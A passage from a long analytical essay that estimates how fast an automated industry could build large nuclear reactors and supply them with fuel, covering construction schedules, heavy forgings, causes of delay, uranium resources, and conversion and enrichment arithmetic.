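These tasks overlap heavily, so the total construction time depends on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay postpones the finish. At the start it usually runs through the excavation and the structure, because the rooms must be built before equipment can be installed in them. The Japanese engineers say that much of their planning involved settling when the building crews would hand over each area to the equipment crews. Later the critical path tends to run through the reactor's coolant circuit. In the schedule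 for the ACR-700, a Canadian design, the site had to be ready when the coolant pumps and two large modules arrived. Seven months of piping work followed, then two months of checks and seven of commissioning before fuel could be loaded.

A mistake in almost any part of a reactor can delay its completion. Construction Equipment Guide reported that workers at Vogtle 3 found a leak in the floor of the spent fuel pool. The owner decided to replace the floor, and for a time the reactor's completion date depended on that work.

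At the first four Chinese units, the top of the containment went on after 54 months, and the generator began supplying the grid 51 months later. Later units have halved the time to the containment top, but most had not yet entered the next stage when Spangler and colleagues published their findings in June 2025. Shidao Bay II-1, the one that had, took 39 per cent less time overall than the first four. The nine CAP1000s under construction have targets of about 4.7 years. Their early progress makes that believable, but the piping, cabling and testing that come later took up half the construction time at the first four units.

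### Steel, concrete and heavy forgings

The bulk materials are easy to supply. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, an older pressurised water reactor needs about 36,000 tonnes of steel and 75,000 cubic metres of concrete (around 180,000 tonnes) per GWe. A steelworks producing four million tonnes a year would make that much steel in a little over three days, and any industry able to build its own factories would already have cement works. Newer designs do not necessarily need less material. The AP1000's steel containment shell is five times as thick as the steel liner in the Westinghouse design it replaced, because the shell has to stand on its own.

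A small part of the steel is much harder to make. A reactor vessel has to withstand high pressure and decades of neutron bombardment, so manufacturers forge each of its rings and heads from a single ingot. They cast the ingot, heat it, squeeze it into shape in a giant press, heat-treat it to toughen the metal, and machine it to size. Much of the ingot doesn't end up in the reactor. *Manufacturing of Large and Integral-Type Steel Forgings for Nuclear Steam Supply System* (1986) describes a 238-ton flange that needed a 570-ton ingot.

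According to the World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*, older reactors needed about 2,000 tonnes of forgings, while the AP1000 and EPR need about twice that. The largest vessels need presses that exert 14,000 to 15,000 tonnes of force and can take ingots of 500 to 600 tonnes. On the association's list, seven presses at six companies clearly meet both conditions. Japan Steel Works has two, China has three, and South Korea and Russia have one each.

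Manufacturers can use a smaller press if they weld the vessel from smaller forgings, although inspectors must then check the extra welds throughout the plant's life. The German firm Saarschmiede said in World Nuclear News' *New press for nuclear market* that its 12,000-tonne press could handle every part of an AP1000, whereas Westinghouse gives 15,000 tonnes as the minimum for the largest parts. An automated industry that designs its own reactors could also choose a vessel to suit its press.

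One large press typically makes the forgings for about four vessels a year, in between other work. The association's figures for Japan, South Korea, China and Russia add up to something like 35 vessels a year, and construction started on only eleven reactors in 2025, so forging capacity is not what limits nuclear power today. It would become a limit if nuclear power grew rapidly, but industry could expand it fairly quickly. Saarschmiede took two years to build its press. The French forge at Le Creusot also took about two years to add a new one, from 2012 (according to New Equipment Digest's *Nuclear Buildup at Creusot Forge*) to mid-2014. Japan Steel Works raised its output from four sets of vessel forgings a year to twelve between 2007 and early 2011.

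The greater difficulty for a young industry is the large capacity of a single press. If a fleet doubles every three years and each vessel has to be ready three and a half years before its reactor starts up, a press that makes four AP1000 vessels a year could supply a fleet of about 8 GWe. A smaller fleet would leave the press partly idle, unless the industry had other uses for it. The industry probably would, because the same presses forge turbine rotors and vessels for oil refineries and chemical plants. Nuclear work makes up only about 5 per cent of the business at China First Heavy Industries, which can equip five large reactors a year.

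A reactor vessel takes much longer to finish than to press. Around 2009, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was aiming to cut the total time from three years to two. Yet World Nuclear News' *Large forging made for Akkuyu 3* describes workers making the bottom of a Russian-designed vessel in two pressings 24 days apart, with six hours of heating before the second. The rest of the two or three years goes into heat treatment, machining, welding and inspection, and presumably a lot of waiting for machines to become available.

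### Pumps, turbines and the many smaller parts

Other components take just as long to arrive. The ACR-700 schedule allowed 33 months each for the steam generators and the turbine generator, 36 for the coolant pumps, 21 even for valves, and 18 for instrument hardware. These figures came partly from recent experience at a Canadian-designed plant in China. They include the time orders wait before manufacturers start on them, so they overstate how long the work itself takes.

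A steam generator is a tall pressure vessel packed with thin metal tubes. It needs shell forgings from a heavy press and a clean workshop where machines can fit and seal every tube. The rotors of large turbines and generators also start as large ingots. In 2013, China First Heavy Industries forged one from a 619-tonne ingot. An industry that already built coal plants would only need to scale up its existing turbine and generator designs.

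Coolant pumps are small compared with any of these, but they caused some of the worst problems. At Sanmen and Haiyang, the sites of China's first AP1000s, the pumps needed extensive redesign and retesting. Each AP1000 uses four pumps. At least two Chinese manufacturers can each make 12 a year for other reactor designs, and a factory with that output would supply three AP1000s a year.

China's experience suggests that an ordinary machine industry can learn to make most of the remaining parts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers accredits makers of nuclear components with its widely recognised N-stamp. Six Chinese manufacturers held it at the end of 2009 and 26 by October 2011, including makers of valves, boilers, electric motors and ships. The main Chinese supplier of control rod drives and of the structures inside reactor vessels began as a machine tool works. A factory in Shandong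 for AP1000 modules took 11 months to build.

A general industry could therefore probably make the concrete, structural steel, piping, cables, cranes, condensers and most valves, provided it could inspect its own work well enough. It would first need to build specialized factories for the large forgings, steam generators, coolant pumps and control rod drives. Those factories would probably take two to four years to build, judging by the build times for the presses and by how fast Chinese firms expanded. The Chinese firms could learn from foreign designs and suppliers, and an isolated industry would need to have that knowledge on file before it started.

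Inspection includes keeping records. The maker of a nuclear-grade part documents the composition of the steel, each weld and each test, so that an engineer can later trace a fault to its source. This paperwork can matter because parts sometimes have real physical flaws. The steel in Flamanville 3's vessel head, for example, turned out to have an uneven composition, and the French regulator approved the head for use only until the end of 2024. Automated factories could record every measurement with little effort, but when measurements were bad, they would still have to scrap parts that took months to make.

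### Why builds run late

Rules and finance cause some of the delay, labour and rework cause more, and the rest comes from the physical processes of hardening, heating and testing. Most of the careful evidence is about cost rather than construction time, though the two tend to rise together.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divided the cost of a standard American plant into 61 parts and tracked them from 1976 to 1987. Indirect expenses, such as engineering services, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72 per cent of the increase in cost, and reactor hardware was a minor cause.

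They then looked at the containment building in more detail, up to 2017. Safety work that directly interfered with construction, such as inspections that interrupted it, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the rise in the building's cost. Research and redesign accounted for another 30 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent or so came from crews and sites performing less well, for reasons other than direct regulatory requirements. These shares are only a rough guide to the whole plant, because the containment's direct costs were only 3 or 4 per cent of total plant costs in 1976 and 1987, and because safety aims also influenced the redesign. Still, they are evidence against the common belief that regulation alone made American reactors slow and expensive to build.

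In a survey of American nuclear sites from that period, craft workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours. Waiting for materials and tools accounted for about a quarter of the lost time, and workers also had to wait for other crews to get out of the way. More recently, workers at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, an AP1000 project in South Carolina, were three to four times slower than industry guidelines at installing steel and eight to thirteen times slower at concrete work.

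Prefabrication did not solve those two projects' problems. Inspectors found poor quality control at the Louisiana factory that made the modules, and the modules then needed repair. An outside audit of V.C. Summer by the engineering company Bechtel concluded that "the issued design is often not constructible". V.C. Summer's owners abandoned the project in 2017 after spending over $9 billion.

Vogtle also shows how hard it is to separate delays caused by regulation from delays caused by rework. The builders had to request more than 180 changes to their licence during construction, and each request took time. But they needed so many because they had started with an unfinished design. A looser regulator would have spared them the paperwork, but they would still have had to do the redesign. Westinghouse's bankruptcy in 2017 caused further delay, because work stopped until new managers took over.

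Physical processes can explain very little of the difference between fast and slow projects. Concrete hardens at the same rate in Georgia as in Shandong, yet Vogtle 3 took four to five years longer than the larger Shidao Bay II-1. The Japanese record sets a tighter upper limit on the time these processes need, because all the hardening, welding and testing at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fitted into about 39 months, including any time the crews wasted. Any delay on site beyond that comes from how people organise, finance, regulate and carry out the work.

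### Whether practice makes builders faster

An industry that copied its reactors many times would gain most if each copy were quicker to build than the last. The American record on cost is discouraging. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four standard reactor designs that US companies had built most often, and found that costs rose with repetition in all four. In three of them, the first plant was the cheapest.

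China's AP1000s, by contrast, became faster to build. Spangler and colleagues found that later units reached each milestone in about 48 per cent less time than the first four, and that the times varied less between units. They credit a settled design, steady orders, domestically made components, and a state-run industry that passed on lessons from one site to the next. The researchers work for the US Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories and their partners, and wanted to show that American costs could fall, but the milestone dates are public and clearly show the improvement.

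The two findings are compatible. American plants with the same reactor model often differed in everything around the reactor, and the rules changed during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Builders were therefore repeating the reactor but not the whole project. Machines could copy a whole project exactly, down to the order of the welds, and a lesson learned at one site could reach all the others the same day. An automated industry should benefit from repetition if any builder does.

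First attempts would still be slow. The first AP1000s took about twice as long as planned in both China and the United States, more because of new parts and untried methods than careless work. In their moderate forecast for the United States, Spangler and colleagues expect the next AP1000 plant to take seven years and the fourth five and a half.

### What round-the-clock robots could save

No robot workforce has built a reactor, so its speed can only be estimated from human builds. If robots could weld, place steel, pull cable and inspect as well as a good human crew, and had a complete design and every part on site when needed, the natural starting point would be the Japanese record of 39 months, because that build had the least wasted time.

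Working nights and weekends gives a limited gain. A site with two 50-hour shifts a week already uses 100 of the 168 hours available, so robots that never stopped would be only 1.7 times as fast, or 3.4 times as fast as a site with one shift. Better coordination would also help, though less than the 75 per cent idle time in the American survey suggests, since the Japanese builders must already have avoided much of it. Crowding would offset some of these gains, because robots also get in one another's way in a small room full of pipes. Overall, speeding up the structural and installation work by a factor of two to three seems reasonable.

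Testing would speed up less. Robots could connect instruments and fix leaks faster, but a thick steel vessel must warm and cool slowly to avoid stress, and operators have to hold pressures and power levels long enough to see whether anything goes wrong. The table's split of the Japanese build is approximate because it uses the seven months of commissioning from the ACR-700 schedule.

| Stage | Japanese record (months) | Estimate with robots (months) |
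|---|---|---|
| Structure and installation | 30 | 10 to 15 |
| Testing before fuel loading | 7 | 4 to 6 |
| Fuel loading to grid connection | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Total | 39 | 15 to 23 |

The Japanese engineers reached a similar figure by studying how human crews might cut the time from first concrete to fuel loading to 21.5 months, using walls of steel plate filled with concrete and far larger modules. Their plan was only a feasibility study, and the AP1000's builders later used walls of that type but installed no more steel per hour than builders had in earlier decades. Crews can lift a module into place quickly, but the welding, piping and cabling at its edges are slow, and robots would have to do those jobs well for the estimate to hold.

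Eash-Gates and colleagues also modelled automation, but only for the containment building and with equipment already on the market. It lowered the cost by 34 per cent, mainly because concrete was placed faster, and the equipment made up about 6 per cent of the remaining cost. This gain is smaller than a doubling of speed, but the estimate is based on human crews doing most of the work.

Builders can assemble large welded structures much faster when they repeat them often enough. American shipyards in the 1940s built more than 2,700 Liberty cargo ships, in an average of 42 days each. Reactors have thicker walls, stricter welding standards and a long series of tests, so the ships' build time doesn't predict a power station's, but it does suggest that the steelwork could be done in well under 15 months.

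Once the site work is this quick, the time needed to make the heavy parts determines the schedule. Chinese builders currently plan to install the vessel about a third of the way through construction, which would be month six of an 18-month project. If a vessel took two years to make, the forge would have to start 18 months before first concrete, and the first electricity would come three years after the order. If automated forges and workshops cut the vessel's production time to one year, the total would fall to two. Production of pumps and steam generators would have to speed up to match. New ways of forming metal might help, but the World Nuclear Association describes their use in nuclear components as still at an early stage.

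An industry could avoid the wait for parts by making them in advance, though a fast-growing one would then have more of its output tied up in unfinished plants. Two to three years from order to power is therefore a fair estimate for a mature automated industry building large reactors, though its first few could easily take twice as long.

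## Uranium mining and how many doublings it could fuel

A reactor cannot start without uranium, however quickly robots build it. Each GWe of new capacity needs roughly 450 tonnes of natural uranium for its first core and about 170 tonnes for each year it runs. Geologists have identified enough uranium for a fleet many times larger than today's. Today's fleet would use it all in about five doublings if it doubled every year, or in about four if it doubled every three years.

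### How miners extract uranium

Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin or zinc, but only unusually rich deposits are worth mining. In an open pit, such as Husab in Namibia, miners strip away the rock on top, blast the ore loose and haul it out by truck. Where the ore lies deeper, they sink shafts and tunnel to it. The two most productive mines of 2024, McArthur River and Cigar Lake in Canada, are both underground. The richest Canadian ore is about 20 per cent uranium and gives off enough radiation that miners do much of the cutting with remotely operated machines.

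The ore then goes to a mill, usually close to the mine. The mill grinds it to a fine slurry and dissolves the uranium with sulphuric acid or, for some deposits, an alkaline solution. It then separates the uranium from the liquid by ion exchange, in which resin beads pick up the dissolved metal and later release it into a cleaner solution. Operators turn the uranium into solid uranium oxide, dry it and pack it in 200-litre drums. According to the World Nuclear Association, this concentrate is more than 80 per cent uranium, while the original ore may contain as little as 0.1 per cent, in which case almost all of the ore becomes waste.

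In-situ leaching, which extracts uranium without moving ore, supplied 55 per cent of world output in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Uranium Mining Production*. Operators drill wells into porous, uranium-bearing sandstone and pump in a solution that dissolves the metal underground. Other wells bring the solution up to a plant that does only the ion exchange and drying. This is probably the easiest mining method to automate, because it relies on drills, pumps, pipes and tanks that any large industry would already make.

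In-situ leaching uses a lot of acid. Mines in Kazakhstan need tens of kilograms of sulphuric acid for each kilogram of uranium. At 50 kilograms of acid per kilogram, the first core of a 1 GWe reactor would take 22,500 tonnes, more than half the weight of the steel in the plant. Uncertain acid supplies have disrupted the plans of Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state producer, in past years, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazatomprom to lower uranium production in 2026*. An industry without oil would also lose one of the main sources of sulphur, which refineries remove from their fuels, and would have to collect sulphur from metal smelters or mine it.

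### Present output and the time to open a mine

Mines produced 61,924 tonnes of uranium in 2024, the most since 2006. World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026) takes this figure from the Red Book, a survey that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the IAEA publish about every two years. GlobalData's *Global Uranium Mining to 2035* estimates 63,900 tonnes for 2025. Kazakhstan mined 39 per cent of the 2024 total, Canada 24 per cent and Namibia 12 per cent. Ten mines accounted for 62 per cent.

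This is slightly less than reactors use. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Fuel Report 2025* (2025) puts their 2025 needs at about 68,920 tonnes, and existing stocks make up most of the difference. The association's *Supply of Uranium* lists stocks of 147,000 tonnes in the United States, the European Union and East Asia together, or only about two years of present demand.

Opening a uranium mine usually takes 10 to 15 years after a deposit is discovered, according to an IAEA review covered in Times of Oman's *Global nuclear expansion faces uranium supply challenge as existing mines decline* (2026). The review also forecasts that output from existing mines will fall by at least half by 2040, so new mines would have to replace that output before total supply could grow.

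Building the mine takes only a small part of those 10 to 15 years. Companies first drill to measure the deposit, then study how to mine it, apply for permits, and wait for prices or long-term contracts that justify the investment. Slow permitting remains a common complaint, and World Nuclear News' *Faster permitting urged for uranium mines* (2026) reports calls at a London mining conference to speed it up. Construction can be much quicker. At Phoenix, an in-situ mine in Canada, site work was to begin in March 2026, with the first uranium due by mid-2028, according to a digest from Uzbekistan's state uranium company (Navoiyuran, 2026). The digest also reports that Rook I, a much larger Canadian mine, had received approval to start construction. The mine could produce up to 30 million pounds of uranium oxide a year, which contains about 11,500 tonnes of uranium, or nearly a fifth of present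 world output.

An automated industry would not have to wait for favorable prices or loans, and it could begin with deposits already measured. Two to three years seems a reasonable estimate for opening a mine at one of these, about as long as it would need to build a large reactor. Undiscovered deposits would take longer because locating the ore requires drilling many holes.

### Fuel demand in a growing fleet

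Suppose that a fleet has a capacity of *C* GWe and that each GWe uses *r* tonnes of natural uranium a year. The running reactors then need *Cr* tonnes a year. If the fleet grows at rate *g*, it also adds *Cg* GWe each year, and every new GWe needs *c* tonnes for its first core. Total demand in tonnes a year is therefore

*C*(*r* + *cg*).

Estimates of *r* agree fairly well. *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand* (Campbell 2026) gives the Red Book's figures for the start of 2025, when 378 GWe of operating reactors required about 64,500 tonnes a year, or 171 tonnes per GWe. The Red Book's general-purpose figure is 160 tonnes, down from 175 because enrichment plants now recover more of the uranium-235 from each tonne. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Markets* allows about 150 tonnes a year per GWe of new capacity.

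The amount of uranium needed for the first core is less certain. The association gives 300 to 450 tonnes per GWe, while *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), a sceptical study of uranium supply, uses about 500. A full core holds several years' worth of fuel, but part of the first load will come out early and needs less enrichment, so that part takes less natural uranium per tonne than later fuel. The calculations below use 170 tonnes for *r* and 450 for *c*.

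If the fleet doubles every year, *g* is 0.693 and the first cores add 312 tonnes to the 170 tonnes that each running GWe needs. The total of 482 tonnes is 2.8 times what a fleet of constant size would use. If the fleet doubles every three years, the total is 274 tonnes, or 1.6 times what a constant fleet would use.

In the World Nuclear Association's highest scenario, capacity grows by about 6 per cent a year, from 372 GWe in 2024 to 966 GWe in 2040, when reactors need over 204,000 tonnes of uranium. The formula gives 190,000 tonnes, about 7 per cent less. At very fast growth, the formula overestimates demand because it counts reloads from each reactor's first day, although a new core runs for a year or more before operators replace any of it. Allowing for a one-year delay lowers the 482 tonnes to about 400.

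Processing time has a larger effect on the mines. The US Geological Survey's *Uranium* (2025) estimates that mining, conversion, enrichment and fabrication can together take two to three years. If uranium reaches a reactor two years after leaving the ground and the fleet doubles every year, miners must supply a fleet four times the size of the one now running. They would need to produce about 1,900 tonnes for each running GWe, eleven times what a steady fleet requires. With a three-year doubling time, they would need about 435 tonnes, 2.6 times the steady amount.

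An industry that started small could rely on a few mines for some time. The McArthur River mine's 7,808 tonnes of uranium a year would be enough for a fleet of 16 GWe doubling every year, or 28 GWe doubling every three years, if processing were quick. But if the present world fleet of 400 GWe began to double every year, it would immediately need 193,000 tonnes of uranium a year, three times what the world's mines produce.

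### How far the identified resources go

The total uranium used during a period of growth has two parts. Each GWe added needs one first core. While the fleet grows from *C*₀ to *C*₁, its reactors also run for a combined (*C*₁ − *C*₀)/*g* GWe-years, each of which uses *r* tonnes. Cumulative demand is therefore

(*C*₁ − *C*₀) × (*r*/*g* + *c*).

With yearly doubling, *r*/*g* is 245 tonnes, so every GWe added accounts for 695 tonnes. Most of this is the first core, because most reactors in the fleet are too new to have used many reloads.

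The Red Book's identified resources include uranium that geologists have measured or can infer with some confidence, and that miners could recover for less than $260 per kilogram. The 2026 edition puts them at just over 8.1 million tonnes as of January 2025. The World Nuclear Association gives 7.82 million from the same edition, but the difference changes the results by only a twentieth of a doubling. The table assumes that the fleet starts at 400 GWe, uses each load of fuel only once, and can use all 8.1 million tonnes.

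| Doubling time | Uranium needed per running GWe (tonnes a year) | Fleet when identified resources run out (GWe) | Doublings | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 482 | 12,000 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 2 years | 326 | 9,000 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 3 years | 274 | 7,200 | 4.2 | 13 |
| 5 years | 232 | 5,200 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 10 years | 201 | 3,200 | 3.0 | 30 |

These results are not very sensitive to the fuel estimates. Industry could double yearly 5.3 times using the association's lowest figures, 150 tonnes for a year's fuel and 300 for a first core, or 4.8 times using 171 and 500 tonnes. An industry that began with a single 1 GWe reactor would reach almost the same final size, but it would take more than thirteen doublings.

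Slower growth leads to a smaller final fleet because the reactors burn more fuel along the way, but that does not make faster growth a better use of uranium. A fleet that reached 12,000 GWe in five years would need two million tonnes of uranium a year to keep running and would have none left beyond the fuel in its cores, so most of it would shut down within about three years. If the industry kept enough uranium to run the whole fleet for ten years after growth ended, it could reach only about 3,500 GWe, or just over three doublings. Keeping enough for sixty years, roughly the life of a modern plant, would limit it to 770 GWe, less than one doubling.

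The table also assumes that miners can extract uranium as fast as reactors need it. With yearly doubling, they would have to extract over four million tonnes in the last year, compared with the 3.3 million that the world mined between 1945 and 2024. Some deposits would be especially hard to empty this quickly. According to NEA and IAEA's *Uranium 2024* (2025), 17 per cent of identified resources are in Australia's Olympic Dam deposit, which is also mined for copper. The mine produced 2,693 tonnes of uranium in 2024, and at that rate it would take about 500 years to extract the rest. A fast-growing industry might well expand the mine, since it would also need the copper, but extracting all the uranium within a decade would require at least a fiftyfold expansion. Without Olympic Dam, the fleet would lose about a quarter of a doubling.

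### Poorer ore and the energy it takes

Identified resources are partly an economic measure, because they exclude uranium that would cost more than $260 per kilogram to recover. The spot price of uranium passed that level in January 2024, when it reached $106 per pound of oxide. A kilogram of uranium yields 45,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so at $260 per kilogram it adds only about 0.6 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, and an industry could afford to mine much poorer ore than people do now.

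But the amount of rock would grow quickly. The table uses the World Nuclear Association's typical concentrations and assumes that the mill recovers all the uranium, though real mills lose some.

| Source | Uranium content | Tonnes to process for a 1 GWe first core | Tonnes for each year's fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rich Canadian ore | 20% | 2,250 | 850 |
| Rich ore | 2% | 22,500 | 8,500 |
| Low-grade ore | 0.1% | 450,000 | 170,000 |
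| Very low-grade Namibian ore | 0.01% | 4.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Granite | about 4 parts per million | 110 million | 42 million |
| Seawater | 0.003 parts per million | 150 billion | 57 billion |

Once ore contains less than about 53 parts per million of uranium, a reactor needs more ore each year than the 3.2 million tonnes of coal that a similar coal plant burns, so nuclear power loses its advantage of handling less material.

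More rock also takes more energy to process. Pearce argues that the energy needed to extract uranium rises in inverse proportion to its concentration, so some of the Earth's uranium can never be a useful energy source. This is right in principle, but present mines are far from that point. The Rössing mine uses 1 petajoule a year, which at its 2024 output of 2,205 tonnes is 0.45 gigajoules per kilogram. A kilogram of uranium yields about 160 gigajoules of electricity. Mining and milling the uranium for a reactor's first core would take less than three days of the reactor's output.

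Rössing's ore contains roughly 300 parts of uranium per million. If energy use rises as Pearce expects, uranium from granite would take 75 times as much energy per kilogram as Rössing's, or about 34 gigajoules. The reactor would still produce nearly five times the energy spent on mining its fuel, but it would be much less useful for growth. Mining the first core would use about 15 petajoules, as much as the 1975 estimate for building the entire plant, and mining the yearly reloads would use more than a fifth of the plant's output. If plants took 62 months to build, the shortest doubling time would rise from 1.6 years to about 2.4. Even this may be optimistic, because the uranium in low-grade rock has to be in a mineral that acid dissolves easily, and much of the uranium in granite is not.

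### Undiscovered deposits, phosphates and seawater

Rosatom Newsletter's *Uranium* reports that the 2024 Red Book counted 10.7 million tonnes in the ground at identified deposits. About 7.9 million of those were recoverable, so even recovering every tonne would add less than half a doubling. More exploration would certainly find more uranium. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Latest Red Book stresses need for boosts in uranium development* (2025) reports that the same edition lists a further 7.9 million tonnes in undiscovered deposits, which geologists infer from the kinds of rock in a region, and about 57 million tonnes in unconventional sources, such as phosphate rock.

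Past warnings of scarcity have proved too pessimistic. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* cites a 2007 total of 5.5 million tonnes of uranium recoverable at up to $130 per kilogram and questions the reliability of such figures. In 2023 the total in that cost class was 5.9 million tonnes, even though miners had extracted more than 400,000 tonnes since 2015 alone. But that is an increase of only 7 per cent in sixteen years, far too slow for a fleet that doubles every few years. Companies and governments spent only $1.8 billion on exploration and mine development in 2023 and 2024, so a larger effort could find more. Sustaining exponential growth, however, would require finding as much uranium during each doubling as people had identified in all the years before.

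Phosphates have already supplied uranium on an industrial scale. Fertiliser makers dissolve phosphate rock in acid anyway, and they can recover uranium from the liquid. Plants in Florida produced just over 1,000 tonnes a year this way between 1981 and 1992, but the process stopped because it was no longer profitable. The world now processes about 250 million tonnes of phosphate rock a year. At a typical uranium concentration of 100 parts per million, this rock contains 25,000 tonnes of uranium, enough to refuel nearly 150 GWe. To get more, miners would have to dig phosphate for the uranium alone. The Red Book's cost tables include very little of the 57 million tonnes. According to the World Nuclear Association, they list only 45,900 tonnes in phosphates and 15,200 tonnes in black shales at under $260 per kilogram.

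Seawater holds far more uranium than all of these. The oceans contain about four billion tonnes of it, dissolved in 1.4 billion billion tonnes of water. Researchers collect it by leaving strips or sheets of polymer in the sea, where chemical groups on the surface bind to the uranium. They then wash the uranium off with a solution. Japanese researchers estimated in 2002 that this would cost about $300 per kilogram, while researchers funded by the US Department of Energy estimated $610 in 2014. At the higher price, uranium would add about 1.4 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, and a first core would cost about $275 million per GWe. Both sums are affordable, but they are projections from small trials, and nobody has built a plant that can supply even one reactor.

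The main difficulty is the amount of water. One GWe of capacity would need all the uranium from about 1,800 tonnes of seawater every second, roughly the flow of a large river. Pumping that much water would take about 18 MW for every metre of height or equivalent resistance, so a system that had to overcome ten metres would use nearly a fifth of the reactor's output. The polymer therefore has to hang in natural currents, spread over a wide area. Machines would have to deploy it, collect it, strip the uranium from it and replace it as it wears out.

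The next table shows how many doublings each source would allow from 400 GWe if the industry had already used every source above it.

| Source | Uranium (million tonnes) | Total doublings, one year each | Total doublings, three years each | Largest scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified deposits | 8.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 | Present mines |
| Undiscovered deposits | 7.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 | Ordinary mining, once found |
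| Unconventional sources | 57 | 8.0 | 7.3 | Phosphate plants; most of the rest untried |
| Seawater | about 4,200 | 13.9 | 13.1 | Small trials |

Undiscovered deposits would add only about one doubling, even if they all exist and can be mined. Unconventional sources could add about two more, but most of that would come from rock that nobody has shown how to mine cheaply. Only extracting uranium from seawater, or using breeder reactors that get much more energy from each tonne, could extend growth well beyond that.

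Waste heat would limit growth on Earth before the uranium in seawater ran out. As Pearce points out, all the energy reactors release, including the electricity once it is used, ends up as heat that warms the planet until it radiates into space. After eleven doublings, a fleet of about 800,000 GWe would release about 2.5 million gigawatts of heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, that is nearly 5 watts per square metre, more than the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

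## Conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication

Between the mill and the reactor, most uranium passes through conversion, enrichment and fabrication plants. For 1 GWe of capacity, these plants handle only a few hundred tonnes of material a year, and enrichment by centrifuge takes little energy. But the plants would still be difficult for an automated industry because they depend on machines and materials that have few other uses, and only a handful of companies know how to make some of these.

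### Turning concentrate into gas

Enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride because it becomes a gas when slightly warm. In the usual process, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Conversion and Deconversion*, operators dissolve the concentrate in nitric acid and separate the uranium from impurities with an organic solvent. They dry the purified uranium to an oxide and react it with hydrogen, then hydrogen fluoride, then fluorine gas.

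Uranium hexafluoride is about a third fluorine by mass, so converting the 170 tonnes of uranium that 1 GWe uses in a year takes about 80 tonnes of fluorine. Most of this can be recovered, because up to 90 per cent of the uranium ends up as depleted hexafluoride, and other plants can turn that back into an oxide and collect the fluorine. Urenco, a European enrichment company, spent about £1 billion on such a plant in England, built to treat 10,000 tonnes of depleted uranium a year and recover about 5,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride. With a plant like this, a fleet of constant size would need little new fluorine, but a growing fleet would have to keep adding to its stock.

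The main dangers are chemical. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists fluorine and hydrofluoric acid, which are harmful to inhale, and hydrogen, which can explode. Inhalation is not a risk for robots, but a fluorine or acid leak could still corrode them and the plant.

Five companies, in France, China, Canada, Russia and the United States, had nearly all the world's conversion capacity in 2020. The association put the total at 62,000 tonnes of uranium a year, but output was only about half that because the American plant was shut and the French one was still starting up. China's share of the total is uncertain. The association counted 15,000 tonnes, assuming China would build enough for its own reactors, but the WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities*, updated in January 2026, lists 3,000. Even 62,000 tonnes would be less than the world's reactors now need, so a rapidly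 growing fleet would require new conversion plants almost at once.

### What enrichment takes

An enrichment plant splits its feed into two streams. The product contains more uranium-235 than the feed, and the remainder, called tails or depleted uranium, contains less. No uranium disappears, so the amounts of total uranium and of uranium-235 must both balance. If *x* stands for the share of uranium-235 in each stream, the feed needed for each kilogram of product is

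(*x* of product − *x* of tails) / (*x* of feed − *x* of tails).

According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel and its Fabrication*, 1 GWe of new capacity needs 16 to 20 tonnes of fuel a year. If the fuel is enriched to 4.5 per cent uranium-235 from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, leaving tails at 0.25 per cent, each kilogram of fuel needs (4.5 − 0.25)/(0.711 − 0.25), or 9.2, kilograms of natural uranium. A year's supply of 18 tonnes therefore needs 166 tonnes of natural uranium, of which 148 tonnes become tails.

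The number of separative work units (SWU) depends on how much uranium the plant processes, how far it enriches the product and how far it strips the tails. The standard formula gives 6.9 SWU per kilogram in this example, or 124,000 SWU for the year's fuel. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives about 140,000 SWU for a typical 1,000 MWe reactor, which the example would reach with tails of 0.2 per cent.

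Modern centrifuges spin the gas so that the heavier molecules collect towards the outside, and use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. The year's enrichment therefore takes 6.2 million kilowatt-hours, which the reactor generates in a little over six hours.

An operator can save uranium by doing more separative work. The table shows the trade for the same 18 tonnes of fuel.

| Uranium-235 left in tails | Natural uranium (tonnes) | Separative work (SWU) | Electricity (million kWh) |
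|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 184 | 112,000 | 5.6 |
| 0.25% | 166 | 124,000 | 6.2 |
| 0.20% | 152 | 138,000 | 6.9 |
| 0.15% | 140 | 158,000 | 7.9 |
| 0.10% | 130 | 188,000 | 9.4 |

Cutting the tails assay from 0.25 to 0.10 per cent saves 36 tonnes of natural uranium a year, enough to run the reactor for over three months. The extra enrichment uses as much electricity as the reactor generates in about three hours. Russian plants normally run at 0.10 per cent, partly because Russia has more enrichment capacity than its customers need. If an automated industry also ran at 0.10 per cent, the identified uranium resources would last about a third of a doubling time longer.

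The main drawback of the lower tails assay is that it requires 50 per cent more centrifuges. A young industry would probably choose a higher assay. At 0.30 per cent, it could run about 10 per cent more reactors on the same centrifuges, as long as it could mine the extra uranium. It could also store the tails and enrich them again once centrifuges were plentiful.

### How fast enrichment can expand

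The World Nuclear Association forecast in 2023 that world enrichment capacity would be about 63 million separative work units (SWU) a year in 2025. In that forecast, four companies own more than 99 per cent of the capacity: Russia's Rosatom with 27 million SWU, Urenco with 18 million, China's CNNC with 10 million and France's Orano with 7.5 million. Urenco now gives its capacity as 17.2 million.

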